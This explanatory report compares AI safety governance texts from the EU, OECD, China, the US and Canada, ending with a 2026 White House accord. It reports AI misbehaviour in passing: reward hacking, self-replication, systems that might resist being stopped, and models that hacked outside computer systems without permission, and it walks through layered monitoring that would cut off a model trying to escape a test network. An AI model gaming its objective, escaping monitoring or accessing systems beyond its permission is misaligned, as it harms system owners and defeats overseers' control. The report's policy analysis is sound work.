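Under general safety, organisations should define the risks of each use and how they measure them, considering misuse as well as faults. They should plan for failure, for example by running a second system in parallel, which need not be AI. They should also be able to tell when a system has changed enough to need a new safety review. This last request is more relevant now that developers update their models so often.

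The group warned that the share of correct answers may be the wrong measure of accuracy, and suggested also counting false positives and false negatives. For example, if one X-ray in a hundred shows a collapsed lung, software that never reports one is 99 per cent accurate but medically useless. The group also asked whether the data represent the environment in which the system will work. A model trained on scans from one hospital's machines may do badly on scans from another's.

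The part on reliability covers fallback plans, which organisations should test in advance, and rules for who triggers them. It also includes a question about whether the developer considered that a system that keeps learning in use might find "novel or unusual methods to score well on its objective function". This is reward hacking again, but the group raised it only for systems that keep learning after release. A model can also learn to do this during its original training and continue after the learning stops, and the list has no question for that case.

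### Accountability: audits, reports and redress

The European Union's expert group asked whether organisations had kept the records an auditor would need, covering how they developed the system, where the training data came from and what the system did in use. It wanted independent outsiders to be able to audit systems that affect fundamental rights, including safety-critical ones, but it did not require audits. It added that companies need not always make their business models and intellectual property public.

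Under the guidelines, an organisation should be able to report on the actions and decisions that led to a system's output. People should also be able to report problems to the organisation, and the questions on fairness cover whether it has set out clearly how and to whom they can do so. The guidelines also call for protection for whistle-blowers, trade unions and others who raise legitimate concerns.

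Redress means that someone who suffers an unjust or harmful outcome has an accessible way to get it put right. For example, a patient's collapsed lung might go unseen for nine hours because the software ranked the scan as routine. Good records would establish which version of the model made the ranking and whether anyone had checked it, but not whether the hospital or the software company owes the patient anything. Pachl raised this problem with Klöver and Fanta when the guidelines came out. She asked who is responsible when several companies are involved, and thought only legislation could answer that.

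### One question, worked through

Under reliability, the group asked whether there is "a proper procedure" for results with a low confidence score. A confidence score is a number that a model attaches to its own output, such as 0.95 for a diagnosis it treats as nearly certain. The list gives no method for answering the question. For the X-ray software, a careful team might go about it like this:

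1. Check that the score means something. Among old X-rays with known diagnoses, the software should be right about nine times in ten when its score is 0.9. If it is right only seven times in ten, a procedure based on the score will let too many errors through.
2. Choose a cut-off. Say the hospital takes 1,000 X-rays a day and 120 of them score below 0.8. At three minutes each, a radiologist needs six hours to read them. A higher cut-off would catch more mistakes, but the hospital would have to find the extra hours.
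3. Decide what happens to the doubtful scans. They should probably go to the front of the queue, since reading a healthy patient's scan too early does less harm than reading a sick patient's too late. Somebody also has to be there to read them at three in the morning.
4. Keep a record of the doubtful cases and look for changes. A sudden rise could mean that the hospital has bought a new machine whose images differ from the training data.

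The software company can do the first step alone, but it needs the hospital for the second and third. This is a strength of the list, because one seemingly simple question leads the developer to ask how many radiologists its customer has on duty. The group recommended that data scientists, front-line staff, lawyers and managers fill in the list together.

The list is weak because nobody checks the answers. It does not define "proper", so a company that sends its doubtful cases to an inbox nobody reads could also answer yes. Organisations may choose the questions they find relevant, and there is no pass mark. In a disclaimer, the experts say they do not guarantee that a system assessed with the list meets the seven requirements, and they accept no liability for losses from relying on it.

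### Who removed the "red lines"?

Metzinger complained mainly that the guidelines left out "red lines", meaning things that nobody in Europe should ever do with AI. He told Klöver and Fanta that the group had asked him and Urs Bergmann, who develops algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, to define them. After several workshops they had a list that included autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automated identification of people by their faces, and AI systems that conceal what they are. Industry representatives then pressed to have the term removed from the whole document, and the published text contains neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable". Pachl gave a similar account and named Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of the technology lobby DigitalEurope, as the member who made sure the term was removed.

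Metzinger called the result "ethics washing", which he defined in his slides as organising ethical debates in order to delay, avoid or replace regulation. The term had already appeared in the title of Wagner's 2018 essay, *Ethics as an Escape from Regulation*. In a newspaper article, excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, Metzinger described the guidelines as "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague". He also dismissed their central idea, trustworthy AI, as "conceptual nonsense", arguing that only people can be trustworthy and that a dishonest company with robust AI will be more effective at behaving badly. Times Higher Education reported that he urged universities to take the debate "out of the hands of the industry".

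Bonefeld-Dahl did not want to comment to Klöver and Fanta. Other people close to the group defended the guidelines with reservations. The digital rights organisation Access Now, whose policy manager Fanny Hidvegi was a member of the group, supported the guidelines' values and objectives in *Laying down the law on AI* but stressed that they could only be a first step. Metzinger himself thought the guidelines were the best text in the world on the subject and wrote that the United States and China had "nothing comparable". The mathematician Olle Häggström had helped him with some passages that the group did not use. Häggström (2019) shared both Metzinger's disappointment and his praise in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*.

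The December 2018 draft by the High-Level Expert Group on AI contains a better argument against red lines. It discusses the same four practices as "critical concerns" and gives a reason to hesitate before banning three of them. Identifying people without their consent can help to detect fraud and the financing of terrorism. Schools and driving-licence authorities already score people for limited purposes. Autonomous weapons might in some circumstances spare civilians. A ban in a few words would also prohibit some acceptable uses, so the group would have had to write exceptions, and it had only a few weeks left.

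Still, comparing the two versions supports Metzinger on the removal itself. The draft includes the sentence "Citizens should never be subject to systematic scoring by government." The final text allows scoring if it is clearly justified, proportionate and fair. Some of the softening came before the draft, which already used the phrase "critical concerns" and recorded that members could not agree on how serious they were. The final version also states that in some situations no trade-off is ethically acceptable, as Metzinger acknowledged in his slides.

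The accusation of ethics washing is harder to prove because it concerns motives. The work on the guidelines delayed the group's discussion of laws but did not prevent legislation. The EU AI Act of 2024 bans some of the practices on Metzinger's list, including certain kinds of social scoring. By the spring of 2020, Metzinger had a different complaint. In *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published in Tagesspiegel Background, he and the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, another member of the group, criticised the Commission's plans for regulation, saying it had not listened to its own experts.

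### Long-term risks, in a footnote

The experts also disagreed about advanced AI, and their December draft noted that its section on "potential longer-term concerns" had been "highly controversial" among them. The section gave three examples: AI systems with conscious experience, artificial moral agents, and a general AI that improves itself repeatedly without supervision. The drafters thought such developments might be very unlikely but in some cases very harmful, so they recommended investing resources in reducing the uncertainty.

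This standard argument about risk does not depend on believing that any of the three is near. Klöver and Fanta report that two members, the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi, nevertheless threatened to resign if the passage stayed. Klöver and Fanta write that the section then "disappeared completely" apart from a footnote. This is slightly exaggerated, because the final guidelines keep a short paragraph that calls for regular assessment of long-term concerns. They move the examples to the footnote, with the comment that many members consider them unrealistic, and drop the recommendation to invest resources.

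The compromise had no practical consequences for developers because the paragraph does not specify who should carry out the regular assessments. The questions on oversight and robustness in the 2020 list would apply to a very capable system like any other, but none covers whether a developer has tested for dangerous abilities or whether a system might resist being stopped.

### The OECD principles

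At the OECD, experts gave advice and governments decided on the wording, whereas in Brussels the experts published under their own name and their text did not bind the Commission. In May 2018 the OECD's committee on digital policy decided to form a group to "scope" principles. More than 50 people from governments, companies, trade unions, universities and civil society met four times between September 2018 and February 2019, and the committee used the group's final paper to draft its own text. Ministers adopted that text on 22 May 2019 as the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which the OECD describes as the first intergovernmental standard on AI.

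The OECD's 2019 recommendation on AI has five principles for everyone involved in AI and five recommendations for national policy. The principles cover inclusive growth and well-being; human rights and democratic values; transparency; robustness, security and safety; and accountability. Governments that adhere to the recommendation make a political commitment, and the OECD expects them to do their best to carry it out. In June 2019 the leaders of the G20, which includes China and Russia as well as the largest OECD economies, welcomed a set of AI principles drawn from the OECD's. By 2024, 47 jurisdictions, including the EU, had endorsed the OECD's principles, according to *Evolving with innovation*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site.

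On safety, the OECD wants AI systems to be "robust, secure and safe throughout their entire lifecycle". They should work properly in normal use, foreseeable misuse and other adverse conditions, without posing unreasonable risks. Because this covers foreseeable misuse, a company cannot excuse a chatbot that helps a poisoner by saying it was not intended for that, if the request was predictable. The OECD does not define an unreasonable risk, and it has no equivalent of the European list of questions for finding one.

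The accountability principle makes "AI actors" answerable for "the proper functioning of AI systems", according to their roles and the context. The term includes everyone with an active part in a system's life, from its designers to its operators. For the X-ray software, that means both the company and the hospital. The OECD expects each of them to manage risks at every stage as far as it can, but does not divide the work between them.

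The OECD's five principles of 2019 do not include a principle of controllability, which Japan had proposed to the G7 in 2016. The OECD filled much of this gap on 3 May 2024, when its ministers revised the text to account for generative AI. The safety principle now calls for mechanisms to ensure that people can override, repair or safely decommission a system that "risk[s] causing undue harm" or shows "undesired behaviour". The OECD listed this change first when it announced the main revisions.

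Overriding, repairing and decommissioning are different remedies. A radiologist overrides the X-ray software by reading a scan that it ranked as routine. The developer repairs it by correcting the model. Decommissioning means taking the software out of service for good, and to do that safely the hospital needs another way to sort its scans. "Undesired behaviour" covers more than harm, so people should be able to step in before anyone gets hurt.

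The new clause is still weaker than it could be. The OECD says mechanisms should be in place "as appropriate", but does not say who must provide them or test that they work. It is unclear whether anyone could do this for a model with public weights, because the developer cannot recall copies that others have downloaded.

In its 2024 revision, the OECD also addressed deliberate misuse and disinformation. It moved the passage on risk management from the safety principle to the accountability principle, and asked AI actors to cooperate with their suppliers and users in managing risks. The next report on whether the principles are still relevant is due within five years of the revision, and after that the OECD requires one only every ten years.

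## What did China's expert bodies ask for between 2019 and 2021?

Three days after the OECD adopted its principles in May 2019, a research institute in Beijing published its own. A Chinese industry body released a draft pledge on 31 May, and on 17 June the government's expert committee published its eight Governance Principles for a New Generation of Artificial Intelligence. *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives*, a 2021 study by the German think tank MERICS, describes these eight as the most official statement of China's approach to AI ethics up to that time. The committee issued 25 articles of Ethical Norms in September 2021. The Norms are much firmer about keeping people in control of AI, but none of the four texts sets a penalty or names anyone to check compliance.

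### Seven experts under a ministry

China's Ministry of Science and Technology set up the committee in March 2019, and the principles came out three months later. DigiChina lists seven members. The chairman, Xue Lan, was a dean at Tsinghua University. Li Renhan came from Shanghai University, Huang Tiejun from Peking University, Gao Qiqi from East China University of Political Science and Law, and Zeng Yi from the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Zhou Bowen worked for the online retailer JD.com, and Yin Qi worked for Megvii, which makes facial recognition software. The committee collected suggestions online, and the investor Kai-Fu Lee reportedly sent written recommendations to its first meeting.

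The committee's work was part of the New Generation AI Development Plan, which China's cabinet released in 2017 and the science ministry leads. The plan called for a first set of AI laws, ethical norms and safety assessments by 2025. The committee's parent body was the plan's Promotion Office, according to the official notice above the Chinese text of the principles, 国家新一代人工智能治理专业委员会's *新一代人工智能治理原则* (2019). CSET's *Profiles of Members of China's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Strategic Advisory Committee* reports that the office brings together 15 ministries and commissions, and that Xue was already advising the science ministry on the plan. Ministry staff helped present the principles to the press, according to CGTN's *China issues 8 principles for AI governance* (2019). The committee was therefore close to the government, although the ministry did not issue the principles as its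 own rules.

### The eight principles

1. Harmony and friendliness: AI should serve the common well-being of humanity and conform to human values, and nobody should abuse it.
2. Fairness and justice: developers should eliminate bias from data, algorithms and products.
3. Inclusivity and sharing: AI should be environmentally friendly, narrow the gaps between regions and help disadvantaged people to adapt. Companies should not monopolise data or platforms.
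4. Respect for privacy: people have a right to know and to choose, and should be able to withdraw permission to use their data.
5. Secure/safe and controllable.
6. Shared responsibility.
7. Open collaboration: countries should work towards an international framework, with full respect for each other's principles and practices.
8. Agile governance.

### "Secure/safe and controllable"

The committee wanted AI systems to "continuously improve" their transparency, explainability, reliability and controllability, and to "gradually achieve" auditability, supervisability, traceability and trustworthiness. It also called for more robustness and tamper-resistance, and for an ability to assess and manage AI safety.

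The committee defined none of these terms. For a gate that recognises employees' faces at the entrance to an office, they might mean the following:

- Auditability: an outsider can go through the gate's records and work out how often it turns away the wrong people.
- Supervisability: a guard can watch the gate at work and step in.
- Traceability: if the gate admits a stranger, engineers can establish which stored photograph it matched and which version of the software was running.
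- Tamper-resistance: nobody can fool the gate with a mask, or by altering the stored photographs.

The last term is broader in Chinese, where it literally means resistance to interference. The English version that China Daily published the same day, the National Governance Committee for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence's *Governance Principles for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2019), uses "anti-interference performance". For example, low sun shining into the gate's camera would count as interference, even though it isn't tampering.

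The committee set no deadline or test and named no supervisor, so a company could spend ten years "gradually achieving" auditability without ever having a system that anyone can audit. The committee also did not say who should develop the ability to assess safety, so the task could fall to companies, standards bodies or the government. Some caution was reasonable in 2019, because researchers could explain little of what happens inside a large neural network. That is a weaker reason for caution about auditability and traceability, because a company can achieve much of both by keeping good records.

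### Responsibility, and AI that does not exist yet

Under "shared responsibility", developers, users and others should have a strong sense of social responsibility, discipline themselves, and obey laws, ethics and standards. The committee called for a mechanism to make clear who is responsible for what, but did not propose how to divide responsibility. If an office gate lets in a thief, for example, the principle does not settle whether the software company or the building's owner should pay. It is more concrete for employees, because the committee thought that people should be told about an AI system's possible risks and effects.

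Agile governance means dealing with risks as they appear and improving management methods as the technology changes. The committee added that research should continue on potential risks from "increasingly advanced AI", to ensure that AI always develops in a direction that benefits humanity. Two months earlier, the European Union's experts had reduced their passage on such risks to a short paragraph and a footnote. The Chinese committee put the subject in its main text but gave no examples, so it is unclear whether it meant machines more intelligent than people or better versions of existing products.

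### The Beijing AI Principles

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which the science ministry and the city government support, was more explicit in its *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* (2019), released on 25 May. The lead drafter was Zeng Yi, who also sat on the national committee. Peking University, Tsinghua University, two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and an industry league endorsed the principles the same day. China Daily's *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for intl cooperation* (2019) names Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent as members of the league. TechNode's *Beijing AI principles a step in the right direction* (2019) counts the three companies as separate endorsers, but the academy's list includes only the league, so they probably endorsed the principles through it.

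Seven of the 15 principles cover research and development, three cover use and five cover governance. The principle on controlling risks resembles the national committee's fifth principle. It calls for "continuous efforts" to improve robustness, reliability and controllability, and distinguishes the security of the data, the safety of the system itself and the safety of its surroundings. The governance principles include caution about uses of AI that could have a huge impact on employment, and cooperation to avoid a "malicious AI race".

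The last principle, on long-term planning, calls for continued research on the risks of augmented intelligence, artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, and for considering "strategic designs" to keep AI beneficial. (Augmented intelligence usually means AI that extends human abilities instead of replacing them.) Three weeks later, the national committee ended its eighth principle in almost the same way, but wrote "increasingly advanced AI" instead of naming the three types. Since Zeng worked on both texts, the committee presumably knew the more explicit version and chose not to use it.

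This long-term outlook had precedents, although Danit Gal, a technology adviser at the United Nations, called it unique among the world's AI principles in an essay comparing the Chinese documents for the innovation foundation Nesta. The Asilomar Principles of 2017 include several on advanced AI, one of them about systems that improve or copy themselves. China Daily reported that an initiative launched at a conference in Shanghai in September 2018 also included risk assessment and security oversight for the "self-improvement and self-replication of machines". This is more useful to a developer than anything about advanced AI in the Chinese principles of 2019, because a developer can find out whether its system can copy itself.

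### A draft pledge for the industry

The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, which was also behind the signed pledge of 2024, released a draft Joint Pledge on self-discipline on 31 May 2019. Luong and Arnold (2021), in *China’s Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance*, counted 511 companies among its 567 listed members. But state-owned companies and government bodies made up nearly half of its top membership tier, and the alliance helped distribute public subsidies to AI firms. A company could therefore have good commercial reasons to support a pledge from the alliance, whatever it thought of the contents.

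The draft has 18 articles, which DigiChina translated. Companies and other signatories would promise, among other things, to:

- evaluate the safety and potential risks of their systems, and keep them controllable throughout their lives
- ensure that people can supervise a system and take it over promptly, so as to avoid the effects of a loss of control
- be able to describe, monitor and reproduce the way a system makes decisions
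- set out the duties at every stage, from research to operation, so that they can quickly determine who is responsible for any harm
- keep testing algorithms for discrimination by race, gender, nationality, age or religion
- carry out ethics reviews

The alliance's wording on control ("ensure") is much stronger than the committee's ("continuously improve"). Taking over at the office gate may only require a guard with a key, but taking over from software that trades shares is much harder, because it can lose a great deal of money before anyone notices a problem. The draft has no separate provision for such fast systems.

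The tenth article, on ethics reviews and industry supervision, impressed Gal most. She thought it brought significantly stronger enforcement than other AI principles had, provided that the pledge materialised. But the industry would only "progressively build" this supervision, and the draft contains no penalty for signatories that break their commitments. The drafters did recognise that supervision requires measurement, and in the eleventh article companies promise to help write standards that make controllability and other ethical principles more measurable. DigiChina found it unclear whether all of the alliance's members would sign a final version.

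### The right to stop a system

The national committee published its Ethical Norms for New Generation AI on 25 September 2021. The document contains six basic norms for everyone and 18 requirements for those who manage, develop, supply or use AI. In a press report that Slashdot quoted, MERICS analyst Rebecca Arcesati called it the Chinese government's first specification on AI ethics after a series of high-level principles.

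The language of gradual improvement is gone from the basic norm on control. People should have full power to make decisions, and the committee gave them three rights:

- to choose whether to accept a service that AI provides
- to withdraw from an interaction with AI at any time
- to suspend the operation of an AI system at any time

For the third right, CSET's *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021) uses "terminate", but the Chinese text on the science ministry's website, 科技部's *《新一代人工智能伦理规范》发布* (2021), uses *zhongzhi* (中止), which is closer to "suspend". A driverless bus can drive on later if its operation is suspended, but may be permanently out of service if its operation is terminated. Another English version, AGORA's *Ethical Norms for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2021), refers to AI remaining under "meaningful human control", but the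 Chinese has no word for "meaningful".

The committee gave these rights to "humans" in general. Read literally, this would let any passenger stop the bus at any moment. The operator or the manufacturer might be a better choice, but the committee did not decide between them. It was more precise about suppliers, who it said should tell users that a product contains AI, state what it can and cannot do, and offer a simple way to leave the AI mode. They should also monitor their systems, work out emergency mechanisms and compensation plans, and be ready to help the "relevant entities" intervene. An inspector could check several of these duties, for example by asking the bus company for its emergency plan.

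The requests to developers changed less. The article on safety in research and development still asks for some qualities to be achieved "gradually", but the list is longer and includes verifiability and predictability. The later text drops the 2019 sentence about increasingly advanced AI and includes only a general request to study the potential risks of AI's development.

AGORA labels the Norms as proposed but not enacted, although their last article puts them into effect on the day of publication. Being in effect means little here because, as CSET points out, the committee specified no means of enforcement and no punishments. For example, it forbade the sale of AI products that fall short of quality standards, but a seller who broke this rule could be punished only under some other Chinese law.

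### Sincere, or for show?

Experts who shared the worries of their colleagues abroad could have written these texts, and so could a government that wanted to impress foreigners.

The people who wrote the Chinese documents seem to have read what others were writing. MERICS finds that key tenets of the 2019 principles closely resemble the European guidelines, and Gal concludes that Chinese principles have more similarities to those of other countries than differences. MacroPolo (2021) noticed a similar closeness to the OECD in a Chinese white paper on trustworthy AI, which surveys dozens of foreign initiatives. But the resemblance doesn't show whether the documents were written for a foreign audience, because people writing for that audience would also borrow from foreign texts.

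The drafters' other work is better evidence that the principles were not only for show. Zeng has served since 2020 on UNESCO's expert group on AI ethics, according to BrainCog's *Advisory and Working Groups*. MERICS sees a genuine wish among Chinese scholars to make AI beneficial, alongside the state's aims. A year after the principles came out, Xue claimed in Yicai Global's *China’s AI Principles Have Met With Initial Success, National Committee’s Head Says* that more AI companies had published internal policies based on them. He was judging his own committee's work, so the claim needs some caution. But he also complained that companies had to do more, especially about users' privacy, and he would probably not have said so if he had wanted the principles only for show.

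Some evidence suggests that the committee was addressing a foreign audience. Its official purposes included promoting the global governance of AI, and an English version of its principles appeared on the day of publication. *The Chinese Approach to Artificial Intelligence* (2021) describes a government that aims to be the driving force in defining ethical norms and standards for AI, and MERICS connects academic exchanges on the subject with official calls for more "discourse power", meaning influence over how the world discusses it. The seventh principle calls for full respect for each country's practices, which would also give China an answer to foreign criticism.

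The expert bodies' requests had little force within China. Sheehan (2022), in *China's New AI Governance Initiatives Shouldn't Be Ignored*, compared three branches of the Chinese bureaucracy and found the science ministry's approach the lightest, since it relied on companies and researchers to supervise themselves. He thought this "quite out of step" with China's increasingly hands-on regulation of technology. The internet regulator, by contrast, was already writing rules for recommendation algorithms. Yet Sheehan also likened the ministry's approach to those of UNESCO and the OECD, so the lack of penalties does not show that the Chinese experts were less serious than the experts at those organizations.

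The most damaging evidence concerns surveillance. Yin Qi of Megvii sat on the committee, and MERICS links the company with software for tracking ethnic minorities. Megvii had its own AI ethics committee, but one of the foreigners listed as members said he had never joined. The government was also using AI to monitor and repress Uighurs in Xinjiang. MERICS argues that China's leaders see no contradiction in this because they put security and stability above individual rights, and that the words "human rights" in the 2019 principles do not imply liberal democratic values.

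This counts heavily against the passages on fairness and privacy, but much less against those on controllability, because a system that tracks a minority can be reliable, traceable and fully under its operators' control. The 2021 Norms forbid people who manage AI, including policymakers and inspectors, from misusing their power to infringe others' legal rights, but without enforcement this ban doesn't protect anyone from the police.

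Ethics reviews are the clearest example of an idea in these texts that later became a rule. The alliance proposed them in 2019, and in July 2021 the science ministry called on universities, laboratories and companies to set up review committees. *Guideline Released for Trustworthy AI* (Yao, 2026) reports that the industry ministry and nine other departments issued trial measures for these reviews in April 2026. The alliance's 2019 draft may have contributed, since Sheehan describes a "policy funnel" through which debates among academics, think tanks and advisers feed into Chinese regulation. An earlier draft of the measures, CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, required organisations that create AI to set up a review committee or hire one. In CSET's summary, the reviewers would confirm that the technology neither endangers human lives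 nor undermines the social order led by the Communist Party.

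## What have AI companies promised the governments of the United States and Canada?

The expert committees of 2017 to 2021 wrote for developers in general, and no company signed their texts. In 2023 the American government approached specific companies. That May, Vice President Kamala Harris met the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, and the companies then asked for a second meeting, on cybersecurity. On 21 July the White House announced eight promises from seven companies. In September, Canada published a code for companies to sign. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed in September 2026, under a different president and after AI models had got into outsiders' computer systems without permission.

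### The eight commitments of 2023

The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) is the fact sheet that went with the announcement. The companies agreed to a longer and in places narrower text, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*. They promised eight things:

1. Red-teaming. Company staff and outside experts test AI systems before release. They look for bias, for hacking ability and for help with biological, chemical or radiological weapons, and they check whether a model can control physical equipment or copy itself.
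2. Information sharing. The companies tell each other, governments and researchers about dangerous abilities and about attempts to get round safeguards. They also promised to set up or join a forum for this, and within a week Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had founded one, the Frontier Model Forum.
3. Protection of model weights. The companies invest in cybersecurity and guard against theft by their own staff. They release weights only when they intend to and have considered the security risks. This doesn't rule out publishing them, as Meta had done with its Llama 2 model three days earlier.
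4. Outside reporting of flaws. The companies make it easy for outsiders to report weaknesses, for instance by paying a bounty for each one, so that they can fix problems that only appear after release.
5. Labelling of AI content. The companies develop watermarks (hidden signals that software can detect) or records of where a file came from. The fact sheet refers to "content", but the full text covers only sound and pictures, so a fake product review from a chatbot needs no label.
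6. Public reporting. For each significant new model, the companies publish what it can and cannot do, what it is suitable for, and how it did in safety tests.
7. Research on societal risks, especially harmful bias, discrimination and threats to privacy.
8. Work on society's problems, such as cancer and climate change.

The White House put the first promise under the heading "Ensuring Products are Safe Before Introducing Them to the Public", but the companies promised only to test their models and named no result that would stop a release. A company whose testers found that a model gave real help with a pathogen could release it the next day without breaking this promise. The company's public report under the sixth promise should cover the tests, but the full text lets the company leave out findings about dangerous abilities if it judges that publishing them would be irresponsible.

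Some of the promises are much easier to check than others. Anyone can see whether a company has published a report on its new model or offers a bounty for flaws. Outsiders have a much harder time judging how well a company guards its model weights, because publishing the details of its security would help attackers. Researchers who later scored the companies had to rely on what the companies disclosed. The eighth promise has little to do with safety, and a company that sells AI to hospitals would keep it through its ordinary business.

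### Only models beyond the frontier

The scope clause limits promises about particular models, including the promise to test, to models more powerful overall than "the current industry frontier". It lists GPT-4, Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2, Amazon's Titan and, for pictures, OpenAI's DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier, so on the day of the announcement the promise to test did not apply to any model that the public could use. The fact sheet leaves out the clause, and its readers would think that the promise covers all of a company's AI systems.

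This limit has some justification. The companies had already released the named models, so they could not promise to test them before release. New dangers are also most likely to appear in a model that can do things no earlier model could. But the word "current" is ambiguous. Suppose one company releases a model in November that clearly beats GPT-4, and a rival releases one in the spring that beats GPT-4 but not the November model. If "current" refers to the frontier in July 2023, both companies have to test. If the frontier moves with every release, only the first company does, and the promise covers only models that beat every earlier one. The list of named models fits the fixed reading better, but the clause doesn't rule out the other.

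There is also no measure of "overall" power. A model that is poor at conversation but very good at designing proteins might fall outside the clause on either reading, even though a biologist would want it tested.

The White House practically had to change the standard for which models were covered in the second round of signing. IBM and Salesforce had no model on the level of GPT-4, so under the July wording they might never have had to test anything.

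### From seven companies to sixteen

Eight more companies signed on 12 September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. Apple followed on 26 July 2024, bringing the total to 16. The later signatories were more varied than the first seven. Nvidia mainly makes chips, Scale AI supplies training data, and Palantir sells software for analysing data. The White House listed the same eight promises for the September group as it had in July, in almost the same words. It had consulted 20 other governments about them, including those of Japan, Britain, Kenya and Chile, but not that of China.

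The Biden administration described the promises as "an important bridge to government action". In October 2023 Biden followed with an executive order that required developers of the largest models to give the government their test results. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and Congress never passed the bipartisan law that Biden wanted.

The promises of 2023 were to last only until similar regulations came into force. California and the European Union have since passed laws on some of the same issues, so a company could argue that its promises have lapsed. But no federal regulation has replaced them, so on a narrower reading they still hold, even though the September announcement has been archived online and marked "frozen in time".

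### Canada's code

Canada's industry ministry published its voluntary code for companies that develop or manage advanced generative AI on 27 September 2023. The code was meant as a stopgap until Parliament passed the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act. That bill lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025, but the code remains in place.

The code applies to generative systems with general-purpose abilities, whether or not they are at the frontier, so it covered GPT-4 from the start. Its measures come under six headings: accountability, safety, fairness and equity, transparency, human oversight and monitoring, and validity and robustness. A table shows whether each measure applies to developers, managers or both. A developer chooses the methods, collects the data, and builds and tests the system. A manager puts the system into operation, controls who can use it and how, and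 monitors what it does. Managers are roughly what other statements call deployers, and one firm can be both a developer and a manager.

Developers and managers have separate duties to monitor a model after release. A bank that uses another company's model in its customer-service chat is the manager, so it watches for harmful uses and effects, including through outside complaints. If a customer complains that the chat explained how to hide a debt on a mortgage application, the bank should tell the developer, restrict what the chat will discuss, or do both. The developer has a duty to keep a database of reported incidents and supply updates. If three other banks have reported the same fault, only the developer can see the pattern. The American promises of 2023 don't divide duties this way because they are addressed only to the companies that signed them, not to their business customers.

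Developers have further duties if a system is open to the public, since more people can misuse it. They should publish its abilities and limits, describe the types of data they trained it on, and offer a free way to detect the content it generates. They should also have a third party audit it before release. The seven American companies had promised testing by outside experts, but not an audit. Canada did not specify what an audit should cover, and it appointed nobody to check whether one had taken place.

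Cohere signed both the Canadian code and the American commitments. The other early Canadian signatories included BlackBerry, the telephone company Telus and several research institutes, so signatories did not necessarily have large models of their own. Tobi Lütke, who runs Shopify, one of the country's biggest technology companies, refused to support the code, writing that Canada needed "more builders" and not "more referees."

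### One accord with two titles

President Trump published the Accord on his social network, Truth Social, on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a two-page document with the signatures on one page, which is presumably why other reporters call it a one-page agreement.

The press has given the agreement two titles. *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), a story by the Indian news agency ANI on Webindia123, calls it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", as does Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, an article for an association of privacy professionals. Mascellino calls it the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", as do Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, and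 Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety. The second title is better supported, because all three articles that use it link to the president's own post, and the White House itself wrote of "the Accord" in December. The other name may be a heading inside the document.

Five chief executives signed: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for his company. Some reports list Musk's company as xAI and others as SpaceX, which took over xAI earlier in 2026.

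### Four layers of controls

Companies that train and deploy frontier models should have "four layers of controls and audits". The quotation marks in the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) show which words come from the document:

1. Internal controls "monitor the capabilities and alignment" of models during training and deployment, in areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They should also ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". (Alignment means, roughly, that a model pursues the aims its developer intended.)
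2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from everyone involved in the first three layers, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

A company might test a new model's hacking skills on a practice network with no internet connection. The first layer of protection might be software that watches the model's commands and cuts it off if it tries to reach anything outside the network. Once a week, the internal team would stage a fake escape to see whether the alarm goes off. The auditor would read the team's records and repeat some of its tests. The directors would then ask why an alarm that failed in March was still failing in May.

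Large companies control their finances in much the same way, with accountants, internal auditors, an outside auditor and an audit committee of the board. This is sensible because each layer can catch mistakes in the one before. But a financial auditor compares the books with accounting standards that the company did not write, whereas an AI company's third-layer auditor checks whether controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends. If the company chooses to check one in every thousand sessions for signs of hacking, and does so, the auditor can report that the control works. Wheeler's main objection in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026) is that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

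Outside standards may still emerge. The companies agreed to meet regularly to work on standards and best practices. Deutscher notes that a start-up called AIUC released a framework for AI safety audits in 2025, with input from several AI companies. The Accord does not commit anyone to using it.

The second layer depends on how much power the internal team has. The companies promised to "empower" the team, but not to let it stop a training run or a release. Basu recounts that, on the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If managers can ignore the team's warnings, the team would satisfy the wording of the second layer only if somebody else fixed the problem.

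The board committee could fill that role. It is probably the most useful addition, since directors can overrule a chief executive, but they may not be independent. At Meta, for example, Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes, so he can replace the directors who are supposed to oversee him.

### "Morally binding", with no enforcer

The companies named no one to enforce the Accord and accepted no penalty for breaking it. The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) reports that the president called the Accord "morally binding" and that safety advocates replied that this is not the same as enforceable.

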